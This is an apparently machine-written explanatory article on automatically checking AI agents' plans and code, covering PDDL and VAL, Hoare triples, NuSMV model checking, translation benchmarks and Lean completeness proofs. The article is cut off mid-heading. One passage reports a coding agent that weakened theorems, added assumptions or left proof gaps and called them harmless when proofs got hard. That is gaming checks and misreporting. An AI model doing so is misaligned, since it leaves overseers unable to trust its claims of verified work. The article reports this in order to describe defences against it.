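# Verifying Agent-Generated Code and Multi-Step Plans with Automated Checkers

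## What a checker does with a plan or a program

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and running actions, such as calling a tool, editing a file or sending a command to a server. Agents now write whole software features and carry out tasks with many steps, and a person or a program has to decide which of that work to accept. A checker is any automatic procedure that takes a plan or a program and accepts it, rejects it or declines to judge. Test suites, mathematical proof tools and a second language model used only to read the code and answer yes or no are all checkers, but acceptance guarantees something different for each.

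A plan is the set of actions an agent intends to take, either as a fixed sequence or as a graph with branches ("if the tests fail, stop"). The state is the set of facts that hold at one moment in the system the agent acts on, such as that the database has a backup or that the tests have passed. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it runs, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The counterpart of an effect for a program is a postcondition, which must hold once the program has run. A specification states precisely what a plan or program must do or must never do, and it is faithful if it allows exactly the behaviour its author intended. A trace is the recorded sequence of actions, inputs and results from one run.

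### Checking a plan one action at a time

Planning researchers needed to check plans automatically long before language models began writing them. Since 1998 they have shared a notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits a problem into two files. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) illustrates it with a delivery example. The domain file lists the kinds of object, the possible facts about them and the available actions (a truck can drive between connected cities). The task file lists the particular trucks and packages, the facts at the start and the goal (the package is in London). A plan is valid if every action can run in order and the goal is true after the last one.

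The standard checker for such plans is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe how they first developed it for the third International Planning Competition, whose entrants produced several thousand plans. For plans whose actions happen one after another and take no time, the procedure is short:

1. Start from the facts in the task file. Treat every fact that the file does not list as false (the closed-world assumption).
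2. Take the next action and test its preconditions against the current state. If one of them fails, reject the plan.
3. Apply the action's effects: remove the facts it makes false, then add the facts it makes true. The result is the new current state.
4. When no actions remain, test the goal. Accept the plan if the goal holds.

Step 3 computes the next state as (S − D) ∪ A, where S is the state before the action, D is the set of facts the action deletes and A is the set it adds. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) explicitly applies deletions before additions, so a fact that an action both deletes and adds ends up true. Plans from language models need an additional check first, because a model can write an action that does not exist or has the wrong arguments. The executor in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*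 (2026) therefore parses each action before it tests preconditions and the goal.

Suppose an agent has to release a new version of a web service with a changed configuration file. The agent can choose from six actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | none | built | |
| Run tests | built | tests passed | |
| Edit configuration | none | configuration updated | tests passed |
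| Back up | none | backup exists | |
| Migrate database | backup exists | new schema | |
| Deploy | tests passed, new schema | deployed | |

None of these facts is true at the start. The goal is for both "deployed" and "configuration updated" to be true. Migrating gives the database its new schema, the table layout that the new version expects. Any edit makes "tests passed" false, because the tests ran on a configuration that no longer exists.

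The agent proposes to build, run the tests, edit the configuration, back up, migrate and deploy. Every kind of action that the release needs is there, and a hurried reader would probably approve it. The checker goes through it like this:

| Step | Action | Preconditions hold? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build | yes | built |
| 2 | Run tests | yes | built, tests passed |
| 3 | Edit configuration | yes | built, configuration updated |
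| 4 | Back up | yes | built, configuration updated, backup exists |
| 5 | Migrate database | yes | built, configuration updated, backup exists, new schema |
| 6 | Deploy | no: "tests passed" is false | plan rejected |

The plan fails at step 6 because of the edit at step 3, which was legal when it happened. VAL can help a little with the repair by working out which facts would have to change to satisfy the failed precondition. Here its advice would be to make "tests passed" true before deploying. It doesn't specify which action should do that, except in simple cases like this one, where only one action can. Running the tests again after the edit gives a valid seven-step plan, while moving the edit ahead of the tests gives a valid six-step plan: build, edit configuration, run tests, back up, migrate, deploy.

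An engineer might still object that the six-step repair runs the tests before the migration, so nobody has tried the new version against the new schema. The checker accepts the plan anyway because the table of actions has no rule that a migration cancels "tests passed". With that rule, the tests would have to be the last step before deployment. The checker's verdict is only as good as the written model of the release. This is a serious weakness if a language model writes the PDDL. On one benchmark surveyed in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into PDDL kept the meaning.

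Given a good model of the domain, though, the check is reliable. It is also fast, even for long plans, because it needs only one pass through the plan. Corrêa and colleagues ran VAL on every plan that their language models produced, including one from GPT-5 with 1,729 steps, and discarded those that failed. Their best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 245 of 360 tasks, against 234 for the best conventional planner. Language models don't guarantee that any given plan is valid, so the count of 245 can be trusted only because VAL checked each plan.

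VAL also checks plans whose actions take time. Such an action can have an invariant, a condition that must stay true throughout the action. In planning operations for the Mars lander Beagle 2, Howey and colleagues had to confirm that the charge never fell below a minimum while solar power recharged the battery and other activities drained it. If the charge changes at a constant rate, VAL only needs to test the two ends of the interval. Otherwise it must also check whether the charge crosses the limit in between.

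The same step-by-step test works on the tool calls an agent actually makes. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' calls one by one, checked each call's arguments and preconditions against the current state, and recorded the first call that failed. One agent, built on GPT-5.4 and following an unchecked plan, reached the right final result on 94% of 200 multi-turn tasks, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls. When a language-model verifier checked the plan before execution, the share of runs without invalid calls rose to 94%. Checking only the end state would have hidden this difference, which matters whenever a wrong call moves money or changes a record that nobody can restore.

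### From one run to every run

A single simulation is enough to check a plan because a fixed sequence of actions and a known starting state allow only one run. A program can run in many ways, depending on its input. Each "if" creates two possible paths, so ten independent branches give 1,024. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

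The way out is to reason about whole sets of states at once. The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced the notation for it, now known as the Hoare triple. He wrote P{Q}R, and most later authors write {P} Q {R}: if the precondition P is true before the program Q starts, the postcondition R will be true when Q finishes. Here is a triple for a program of one line, which adds one to x:

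{x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}

To prove that x ≥ 1 holds after the assignment x := x + 1 whenever x ≥ 0 held before it, a checker replaces x in the postcondition with x + 1. This turns "x ≥ 1" into "x + 1 ≥ 1", which is equivalent to the precondition, "x ≥ 0". The proof covers every integer from zero upwards without running the program.

A checker can verify a long program piece by piece, much as it verifies a plan action by action. Hoare's rule of composition allows one piece of code to follow another if the first provably establishes the condition that the second requires. A plan validator similarly checks that the state after each action meets the requirements of the next, but it tracks the facts of a single state, while a Hoare condition may describe billions of states.

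Two of Hoare's reservations still apply to modern tools. His triple guarantees its postcondition only if the program finishes, so a program that loops forever satisfies any postcondition, and termination needs a separate proof. The proof above also assumes ordinary arithmetic. On a machine where the largest integer plus one wraps round to zero, the triple is false for exactly one value of x.

### Five kinds of check

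Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Passing guarantees correct behaviour on those inputs, provided the expected results are correct. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that tests can reveal bugs but can never prove that none are left. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out the exception he allowed: if a function has few enough possible inputs to try them all, the tests amount to a proof, but most functions have too many. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, assembled 424 short programs that had passed the strongest public tests for their tasks. Later counterexamples showed that 79 of them were defective, 29 of those only at the limits of a number type. One advantage of testing over the proof methods is that it runs the real program, including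 the compiler and libraries.

Model checking searches the states of a formal model for a violation of a stated property. Engineers usually write the property in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always or eventually, and the model as a graph of states (a Kripke structure). In a model of the release example, any action can happen whenever its preconditions hold. The six facts give at most 64 states, so a computer can visit them all. A search for a state where the service is live while "tests passed" is false finds a counterexample: build, run tests, back up, migrate, deploy, edit configuration. This can happen because no rule stops anyone from editing the live configuration. If the search had found nothing, the guarantee would have covered every run of the model, however long. A bounded search covers only runs of up to k steps. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*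 (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a search turns the question "is there a violation within k steps?" into a logical formula for a solver. With k set to five, it would miss this counterexample, which needs six steps. The number of possible states doubles with every yes-or-no fact, a difficulty known as state explosion.

Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus work on the code itself. They turn the code and its specification into logical formulas and pass these to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for values of integers, arrays and other data types that make a formula true. For the one-line triple, the solver looks for an x with x ≥ 0 and x + 1 < 1. No such x exists, so the verifier accepts the code. When the solver does find a value, it points to a possible bug. If the solver runs out of time, it remains unknown whether the code meets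 its specification. For loops, whoever writes the code usually has to help the verifier by supplying a loop invariant. Acceptance means that the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition, assuming that the verifier and solver have no relevant bugs. It doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on agents that wrote security software with machine-checked proofs. Standard test data, trials with other software and human review of the specifications still caught errors that the proofs had not ruled out.

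With a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or an agent supplies the proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. Abdulaziz and Lammich explain why the kernel's size matters. The large tools around it help to find proofs, but a bug in one of them can only produce a proof that the kernel rejects, never a false theorem. They used Isabelle to prove a plan validator correct. The result still depended on trusting the definition of a valid plan, Isabelle itself, and the unverified code that reads the input and prints the answer. Proof assistants are appealing for agents' work because a reviewer can read the specification and skip the program. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) gives the example of reading a 25-line specification instead of auditing 5,000 lines of generated code.

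A language model can also read the requirement and the code and give a verdict. The verdict comes with no guarantee, only an error rate measured on similar cases. Farrag gave six recent models short Python and Java programs, some with planted bugs. After corrections to the benchmark's labels, the models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs. They rejected 3.7% of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked to explain and fix the fault. In a batch of 100 programs with 10 buggy ones, the longer request would therefore produce about five false alarms and almost never let a bug through. These error rates are low, but the programs were small. Farrag also cites a trial on hardware designs in which twelve models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. Still, a model needs no formal specification and can explain what is wrong. One model traced a fault in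 a greatest common divisor function to the call where the function started repeating itself, and supplied a fix that passed the tests.

### False accepts and false rejects

A checker is sound if it never accepts wrong work (a false accept) and complete if it never rejects correct work (a false reject). Neither property is useful alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Farrag found something close to an accept-everything checker in the code released with an earlier study. The code defined the tests for one benchmark but never called them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. Once he made the code call its tests, all 252 failed, and so did 26 of the 533 supposedly correct entries.

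The plan-checking procedure is sound and complete with respect to its model because it tests everything that the definition of a valid plan mentions, but an implementation may have bugs. In 2018 Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL could confuse two different facts, P(OA, OB) and P(O, AOB), because the arguments of both become OAOB when joined, and they built invalid plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans that contained an action without preconditions. (Three of the six release actions have none.) The problems from past planning competitions had revealed neither bug. Abdulaziz and Lammich proved that their own validator accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid, which rules out both false accepts and false rejects.

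No checker can be sound, complete and certain to finish on every program and every specification. This follows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, and it means designers have to give up at least one of these properties. Program verifiers are incomplete, so they fail on some correct code until the author adds hints. Testing is unsound, and a language model's verdict is neither sound nor complete.

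The terms "sound" and "complete" are also applied to things other than checkers. Corrêa and colleagues use them for planners. A sound planner produces only valid plans, and a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses them for specifications, where their meanings are reversed from their use for checkers. A sound specification does not reject correct programs, and a complete one rejects incorrect ones. In one of his examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that returns the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists, without repeats, and expert reviewers had graded it "strong". But a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, so even a perfectly sound program verifier would accept that function.

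### Why agents raise the demand for checking

Agents produce code faster than people can read it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub as they adopted successive generations of AI tools. Among developers who had progressed to autonomous agents, commits (recorded bundles of code changes) rose by 180%, while the number of projects they worked on rose by 50% and releases by only 30%. The economists attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing pull requests, the proposed changes that need approval before they enter a shared code base. They infer this from the pattern of the figures, which is what one would expect if writing code had become much easier but approving it had not. They did not time any reviewers, so some of the gap may have other causes.

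Lahiri adds that generated code is harder to review than its quantity alone would suggest, because it looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests even when wrong. Many developers respond by accepting it with little or no review. Automatic checks can do part of the review, but somebody still has to state what the code should do. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports from experience that once agents could easily produce verified code, the slow part of the work was specifying it correctly and reviewing it against the published standard.

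## Translating a written plan for a model checker

Agents usually write their plans in ordinary language, which a model checker can't read, so someone must first translate them into a formal model. Experts used to do this. In October 2025, Ramani and colleagues at J.P. Morgan's AI research group used a language model instead. Their system starts with a written plan, a description of the available actions and a goal. GPT-4o or GPT-5 translates all three into the input language of NuSMV, an established model checker, which then checks whether the plan reaches the goal.

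### Kripke structures and temporal logic

The formal model is a Kripke structure, K = (S, S₀, R, L). S is a finite set of states, and S₀ is the set of states in which a run may begin. R is the set of permitted moves from one state to another, and L labels each state with the facts that are true there. In the release example, S contains the 64 possible states, S₀ contains one state (all six facts false), and R contains a move for every action that can happen. Runs in a Kripke structure go on forever, so the last state of a finished plan needs a move back to itself.

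The goal and any other rules go into linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes whole runs instead of single states. It adds four operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

| Formula | Meaning | Example from the release |
|---|---|---|
| X p | p holds in the next state | G (backup exists → X backup exists): nobody ever deletes the backup |
| F p | p holds now or at some later moment | F deployed: the new version goes live eventually |
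| G p | p holds now and at every later moment | G (deployed → tests passed): the service is never live with "tests passed" false |
| p U q | q holds at some moment, and p holds at every moment before it | (not deployed) U (tests passed): nothing goes live before the tests pass, and they do pass |

The last two examples are both reasonable readings of "test before you deploy", but they can give different results. If someone edits the configuration after deployment, the run breaks the G rule but satisfies the U rule, so whoever translates the sentence has to choose one reading.

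### The release plan in NuSMV

Ramani and colleagues break the translation into four steps:

1. Turn each fact into a true-or-false variable.
2. Set the variables to their starting values.
3. Turn each action into a conditional update. The preconditions become a guard, and the effects become the new values.
4. Add a counter called "stage" that makes the actions happen in the planned order.

Here is part of the result for the faulty plan from the previous section (build, run tests, edit configuration, back up, migrate, deploy). It leaves out the declarations and updates of the other four facts.

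```
VAR
  stage        : 0..6;
  tests_passed : boolean;
  deployed     : boolean;
ASSIGN
  init(stage)        := 0;
  init(tests_passed) := FALSE;
  init(deployed)     := FALSE;
  next(stage) := case
      stage < 6 : stage + 1;
      TRUE      : 6;
    esac;
  next(tests_passed) := case
      stage = 1 & built : TRUE;      -- run tests
      stage = 2         : FALSE;     -- edit configuration
      TRUE              : tests_passed;
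    esac;
  next(deployed) := case
      stage = 5 & tests_passed & new_schema : TRUE;   -- deploy
      TRUE                                  : deployed;
    esac;
LTLSPEC F (deployed & configuration_updated)
```

In each "case", NuSMV uses the first line whose condition is true, and the final line keeps the old value. As before, the edit cancels the test result and blocks deployment, so NuSMV reports that the goal formula is false and prints the run that violates it, state by state. The printout shows where "tests_passed" changed.

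NuSMV can look for that run with a bounded search of up to k steps, known as bounded model checking. It makes a separate copy of all the variables for each moment from s₀ to sₖ and joins them in one formula:

Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (the run s₀, …, sₖ violates the property)

"Init" means the first state is a permitted start, and each "Trans" means the next state follows by the rules. A program called a SAT solver then searches for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula. Any solution is a counterexample. For F (goal), the last part requires the goal to be false in every copy and the final state to lead back to an earlier one or to itself, because only an endless run can avoid the goal forever. The bound k = 6 misses no counterexamples here, because a fixed plan of six actions reaches no new state after stage 6.

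Checking F (goal) can accept a plan that VAL would reject. In the encoding above, an action whose guard fails does nothing, and the stage counter still advances. Suppose the plan is to build, edit, run tests, migrate, back up, migrate again and deploy. VAL would reject it at the first migration because there is no backup yet. NuSMV would skip that migration, carry out the second and accept the plan. On a real server, the first migration would probably run without a backup. F (goal) also accepts a plan that reaches the goal and then undoes it, whereas VAL tests the goal only at the end. Both faults are easy to fix by adding a variable that records any failed guard and by testing the goal at the last stage. Ramani and colleagues describe neither fix.

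### Results on PlanBench

The test came from PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. One of its tasks is to decide whether a given plan works and, if it doesn't, to explain why. Ramani and colleagues used only the yes-or-no part. They gave each language model one worked example of a translation. For comparison, they asked each one to judge the plans directly, without NuSMV.

GPT-5 was more accurate when it judged plans directly (99.59%) than when NuSMV checked its translations of them (95.89%). The NuSMV figure is also inflated, because it excludes the 6.87% of plans for which NuSMV could not read GPT-5's file. If those count as failures, the NuSMV method gave the right verdict on about 89% of plans (0.9313 × 0.9589). The table applies the same correction to both language models.

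| Method | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, judging directly | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 89.3% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o, judging directly | 80.4% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.0% | 31.3% | 34.6% |

The formal route also took GPT-5 about three times as long. Nearly all of the route's wrong verdicts were rejections of valid plans, probably because most translation errors keep the formal plan from reaching its goal. Only about 0.6% of the plans that NuSMV accepted were invalid. With GPT-4o, NuSMV's acceptance was much less reliable than the model's direct approval. About 41% of the plans that passed NuSMV were invalid, against 3% of those that GPT-4o approved directly.

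Translating the plan into a formal model produces a file that a person can read, correct and run again, and the checker always returns the same verdict for the same file. An engineer can also use the file to check other properties. For example, checking whether the service can ever be live on an untested configuration takes one more line. When a plan fails, the counterexample shows how. GPT-5 could also explain a verdict it gave without the checker, but nothing guarantees that the explanation reflects how it reached that verdict.

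These benefits depend on the formal model being right, but the accuracy figures compare only verdicts, so a garbled model of a bad plan counts as a success if NuSMV rejects it. Ramani and colleagues found cases in which GPT-5's formal model passed without fully representing the plan. Dantas and colleagues point out in their review that nobody has verified whether the generated structures have the intended meaning.

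### When a plan has more than one run

NuSMV was more complex than necessary for the plans in this experiment, since each plan had only one run and a simulator such as VAL could have followed it. Model checking is useful when a plan branches or when an action's outcome is uncertain.

VAL accepts the repaired release plan (build, edit configuration, run tests, back up, migrate, deploy) because, in the table of actions, running the tests always makes "tests passed" true. Real tests can fail, so in NuSMV an engineer can write the new value as {TRUE, FALSE}, and the checker then covers both outcomes. The rule G (deployed → tests passed) still holds, since the guard blocks deployment after a failure. The rule G (new schema → F deployed), which requires that a migrated database always gets the version it was migrated for, fails. NuSMV finds a run in which the tests fail, the plan backs up and migrates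 anyway, and the old version of the service has to work with a database laid out for the new one. Adding a branch that stops the plan if the tests fail fixes this.

With one uncertain outcome, a simulator could simply try both runs. With many, the runs multiply as they do in a program, and their number is unlimited if a colleague may edit the configuration at any time. A model checker handles all of these together, as long as the number of states stays manageable. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and none of the studies they reviewed applied model checking to realistic software tasks, where a plan may have hundreds. (Checkers for agents' tool calls meet branching plans constantly, and a later section covers them.)

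### How faithful are the translations?

A translation can be a valid file and still describe the wrong task. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) measures how often this happens. Its benchmark pairs 145,918 descriptions of planning tasks with correct PDDL task files. The tasks come from three standard domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

Earlier evaluations checked only whether a planner could solve the generated file and whether a validator accepted the resulting plan. Both tests rely on the generated file alone, so a file describing an entirely different task can pass them. Zuo and colleagues instead compared the generated file with the correct one. Their program turns each file into a graph whose nodes are the objects and facts. It then adds to each goal the facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached, so that a brief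 goal and a detailed one can match. The two files are equivalent if some renaming of the objects makes the graphs identical.

In 2024, GPT-4o wrote a well-formed file for 96.1% of descriptions and a solvable one for 94.4%, but a correct one for only 24.8%. The best language model that Zuo and colleagues trained for the task reached 34.2%. Some of these failures were relatively minor. The language models often declared types for their objects, as many published versions of the same domains do, although the domain file they were given had no types. Accuracy rose considerably when the comparison ignored these declarations.

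Those figures, which Dantas and colleagues still quote in their review, are out of date for the strongest language models. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on samples of 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of repair. GPT-5.5 produced a correct file in 93% of cases, or 98% with a worked example in its instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 100% with or without the example, and 97% to 98% before any repair. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and older model, reached only 27% without the example and 42% with it, which suggests that the samples were not unusually easy.

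Planetarium's descriptions come from templates and stay close to the wording of PDDL. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, used goals that video game testers had written informally. Each of the six language models they tried translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The remaining failures came partly from ambiguous wording and partly from things the domain file could not express.

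There is less evidence about harder translations. Rosa and colleagues also tested tasks with durations and numerical quantities. Their pipeline accepted 93% to 100% of the files from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file exactly. A file can describe the task accurately without matching the reference, but no equivalence test exists for these domains. The true share of correct files could therefore lie almost anywhere between the exact-match and acceptance rates.

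A bigger gap is that the benchmarks don't test whether a language model can write the domain file. *PDDLCoder* (2026) notes that Planetarium supplies a fixed domain and that PlanBench's prompts spell out every action's preconditions and effects. The model never has to work out these rules itself. In the release example, the domain file must state whether a migration cancels "tests passed", and a perfect score on Planetarium doesn't show whether a language model would get that right.

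Automatic feedback catches only some translation errors. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery task whose file leaves out the connection between two places. The file is well formed, but the truck can't move, so the planner fails, and the language model gets feedback that something is missing. If a file for the release left "configuration updated" out of the goal, the task would become easier. The planner would find a plan, VAL would accept it, and the new version would go live with the old configuration and no error message.

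To catch errors like this, Rosa and colleagues had a language model compare each file with the original description. They then checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The model had approved three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the seventeen faithful ones. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini, so a stronger model might do much better, but the audit is too small to show how reliable such comparisons are.

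### Letting users correct the rules

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio et al., 2025) is a planning assistant that lets users check how their requests have been translated, since they know what they meant. GPT-4 extracts the constraints from a request and fits them to LTL templates, which cover such things as fixed times, the order of events and situations that must never occur. The user sees each rule in plain English and can confirm it or ask for another attempt. A model checker then tests GPT-4's plan against the confirmed rules and sends any violations back to GPT-4, for up to three planning attempts in all.

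Each rule in VeriPlan also has a strictness slider. A rule set to 100% is binding. Below that, VeriPlan includes the rule in a check only with some probability, so an accepted plan may never have been checked against it. One participant, planning how to escort patients through a hospital, chose 70% for the rule that no one travels unescorted, which was part of the hospital's safety protocol in the scenario.

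Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions of it. They rated the full system significantly higher than a plain language model for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, though not for ease of use. Removing the step for confirming rules also lowered all three ratings. Five people gave up on that version after at most two attempts because it had misread their constraints and they could not correct the errors. These ratings are opinions, and Lee and colleagues did not report how many of the final plans were correct. With only twelve participants, the study also gives little evidence of how often users catch a mistranslated rule.

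Users may miss some mistakes because they review an English version that a language model has translated back from the formula, and never see the formula itself. One of the example rules that Lee and colleagues published is that a robot keeps cleaning until it finishes or its battery runs out. The formula printed beside it is "cleaning U (complete or *not* battery dead)". Because of the stray "not", the condition after U is already true while the battery still has charge, so a robot that never starts cleaning obeys the rule. A language model translating this back into English could easily restore the sensible meaning and hide the mistake. The section on Verus-SpecGym discusses the same problem in specifications for programs.

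### Do better planners still need outside checkers?

The best-known argument for keeping the checker separate from the language model dates from 2024, when language models were poor planners. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2024) argued that language models could neither plan nor verify plans by themselves. It proposed a loop in which the language model suggests a plan, outside critics test it, and the language model tries again using their objections. Critics that judge correctness must be sound; the paper's example for PDDL is VAL. A language model may act as a critic only of style or preference. Any plan that leaves the loop is then valid according to the critics' model, even if the language model that wrote it is unreliable.

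At the time, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from the plan validator VAL, success rose to 82% on block-stacking problems and 70% on delivery problems. It stayed near 10% on a version of the block problems with misleading names, which suggested that GPT-4 was recalling familiar plans more than working them out. In a related experiment on graph colouring, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers, because it rejected correct solutions it had already found.

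Later language models have overturned much of this. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name in their tasks with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, three fewer than the best conventional planner. GPT-5's total fell more, from 205 to 152. On four PlanBench task sets, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of 97% for Gemini 3 Flash, whether it planned directly or went through PDDL. The claim about verification no longer holds either, at least for short plans, since GPT-5 scored 99.59% in the J.P. Morgan experiment.

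Progress has been uneven, though. GPT-5.4 solved all the problems in three of those four task sets when it used PDDL, and did much worse without it. When Jiang and colleagues tested direct planning on PlanBench's misleadingly named block problems, GLM-5 solved 82% and GPT-5.2 only 6%. A small language model they had trained to write PDDL solved 87% with the help of a conventional planner. PlanBench is also an easy test by current standards. Its ordinary block problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while Corrêa and colleagues used up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Nobody has shown that a language model can judge plans of that length as reliably as it judges short ones.

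The case for an outside checker therefore now depends on how much work it takes and what it guarantees, rather than on language models being bad at planning. Where a trustworthy PDDL model already exists, VAL quickly gives a verdict that holds regardless of who wrote the plan, so there is little reason to leave it out. Where none exists, the J.P. Morgan results favour asking a strong language model to check a short, fixed plan. Translation becomes worthwhile when the plan branches, or when the same rules will apply to many plans. Kambhampati and colleagues had the second case in mind when they asked for human experts to review the model of the actions once per domain, after which the checkers use it for every later plan.

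## Proving a planning program correct for every problem in a domain

Even after experts have reviewed a domain's model, VAL has to check every new plan separately. An alternative is to verify a generalized plan, which is a program that takes any problem from one domain and returns a plan for it. *GenePlan* (2026) defines it as a function from problems to valid plans. Because the program has loops and branches, the same short code can plan deliveries of three packages or three thousand. Verifying that code with a single proof covers every plan it returns.

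Language models can already write such programs. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) had four models write them in Python for 17 domains. In the best setup, the programs solved 82% of the test problems on average, and in 14 domains at least one program solved them all. The researchers then read the code of the programs with perfect scores to judge whether they would work on other problems. They concluded that these programs would solve any problem the benchmarks' generators could produce, but that some would fail on problems just outside that range. For example, the programs for the Ferry domain fail if a car is already aboard at the start.

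In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) replaced the manual reading with a proof that Lean checks. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the program and its proof can be in the same file. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote both for 12 of 13 domains. Earlier automatic proofs of this kind had covered only simple cases, such as clearing a single block.

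### The theorem

A generalized plan is complete if it solves every problem in the domain, so a proof of completeness needs a definition of which problems the domain includes. PDDL has no notation for this, and the limits are usually in the code that generates benchmark problems. Stein and colleagues wrote them in Lean as two conditions, ValidInit for the starting state and ValidGoal for the goal. In their Spanner domain, a man walks a one-way path from a shed to a gate, collects spanners that each work only once, and tightens the nuts at the gate. ValidInit requires, among other things, at least as many spanners as nuts. Without that rule, some problems would have no solution and the completeness theorem would be false.

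For a program called solve, the theorem is:

∀ s, g: ValidInit(s) ∧ ValidGoal(s, g) → Executable(solve(s, g), s) ∧ run(solve(s, g), s) ⊨ g

In words, for any valid starting state s and valid goal g, every action in the plan that `solve` returns can run when its turn comes, and g holds in the final state. VAL checks the same two properties for one plan, whereas the theorem covers infinitely many problems.

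The work divides up like this:

| Source | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| The researchers, partly from existing benchmarks | the PDDL domain file, ValidInit and ValidGoal, invariants (such as "every nut is either loose or tight"), a strategy in pseudocode, six small test problems |
| Conventional software | the domain in Lean, and routine lemmas about what each action changes |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | the program, proofs that every action preserves the invariants, and the completeness proof |

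### The proof loop

1. GPT-5.6-Sol turns the strategy into a Lean program. Lean must accept the code, and VAL must accept the program's plans for the six test problems. Any error goes back to the model, up to four times. Ten of the 13 programs needed no correction, and the other three needed one.
2. The model proves that each kind of action turns a valid state into another valid state. It gets up to five tries.
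3. It writes the whole completeness proof. If Lean reports an error, the model sees the message and writes the entire proof again, up to six times. This worked for seven domains.
4. In the other six, the model replied that the proof was too complex to write at once. The system then asked for a sketch that lists the necessary lemmas, with some still unproved. It adds these to the file one at a time and sends back only the one that Lean rejects, so the accepted parts survive. The model may add lemmas it had forgotten. The attempt ends if the same lemma fails six times in a row. Five more domains succeeded this way.

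A model that can't prove a theorem may change the theorem instead. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes this happening when Claude Code wrote a compiler in Lean under Rinard's supervision. When proofs became hard, the agent weakened conclusions, added assumptions, or left gaps and argued that they were harmless. Stein and colleagues therefore require the exact theorem and reject custom notation, which could change its meaning. They also reject axioms beyond Lean's standard ones, rebuild the complete file from scratch, and run Lean's standalone checker on it.

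Here are six of the 12 successes:

| Domain | Task | Exchanges with the model for the proof | Definitions and lemmas it wrote | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | pack objects, heaviest first | 3 | 9 | 9 min |
| Ferry | carry cars one at a time | 3 | 7 | 12 min |
| Logistics | move packages by truck and plane | 3 | 46 | 20 min |
| Blocksworld | rearrange towers of blocks | 24 | 42 | 30 min |
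| Spanner | tighten the nuts | 36 | 46 | 49 min |
| Rovers | gather data with several rovers | 45 | 66 | 54 min |

The paper doesn't report token use or monetary cost. In the earlier Python experiments, generating the programs alone used almost 15 million DeepSeek tokens across all 17 domains and cost about $5.50 in total.

Rovers is the most impressive result, because the Python programs had solved at most 60% of its test problems. But the researchers had checked every strategy beforehand and corrected it where necessary, so the experiment measures how well GPT-5.6-Sol can implement a known solution and prove it correct. It provides little evidence of whether the model could find one. The task was also easier because the researchers left out Beluga, where language models struggle to find any general strategy, and two domains in which it is hard to specify which problems are solvable.

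The one failure was Transport, a domain where trucks with limited space deliver packages. The program for it solved every easy and medium problem from a 2023 planning competition, so it may well be complete, but nobody has proved that it is.

### A worked example: stacking blocks

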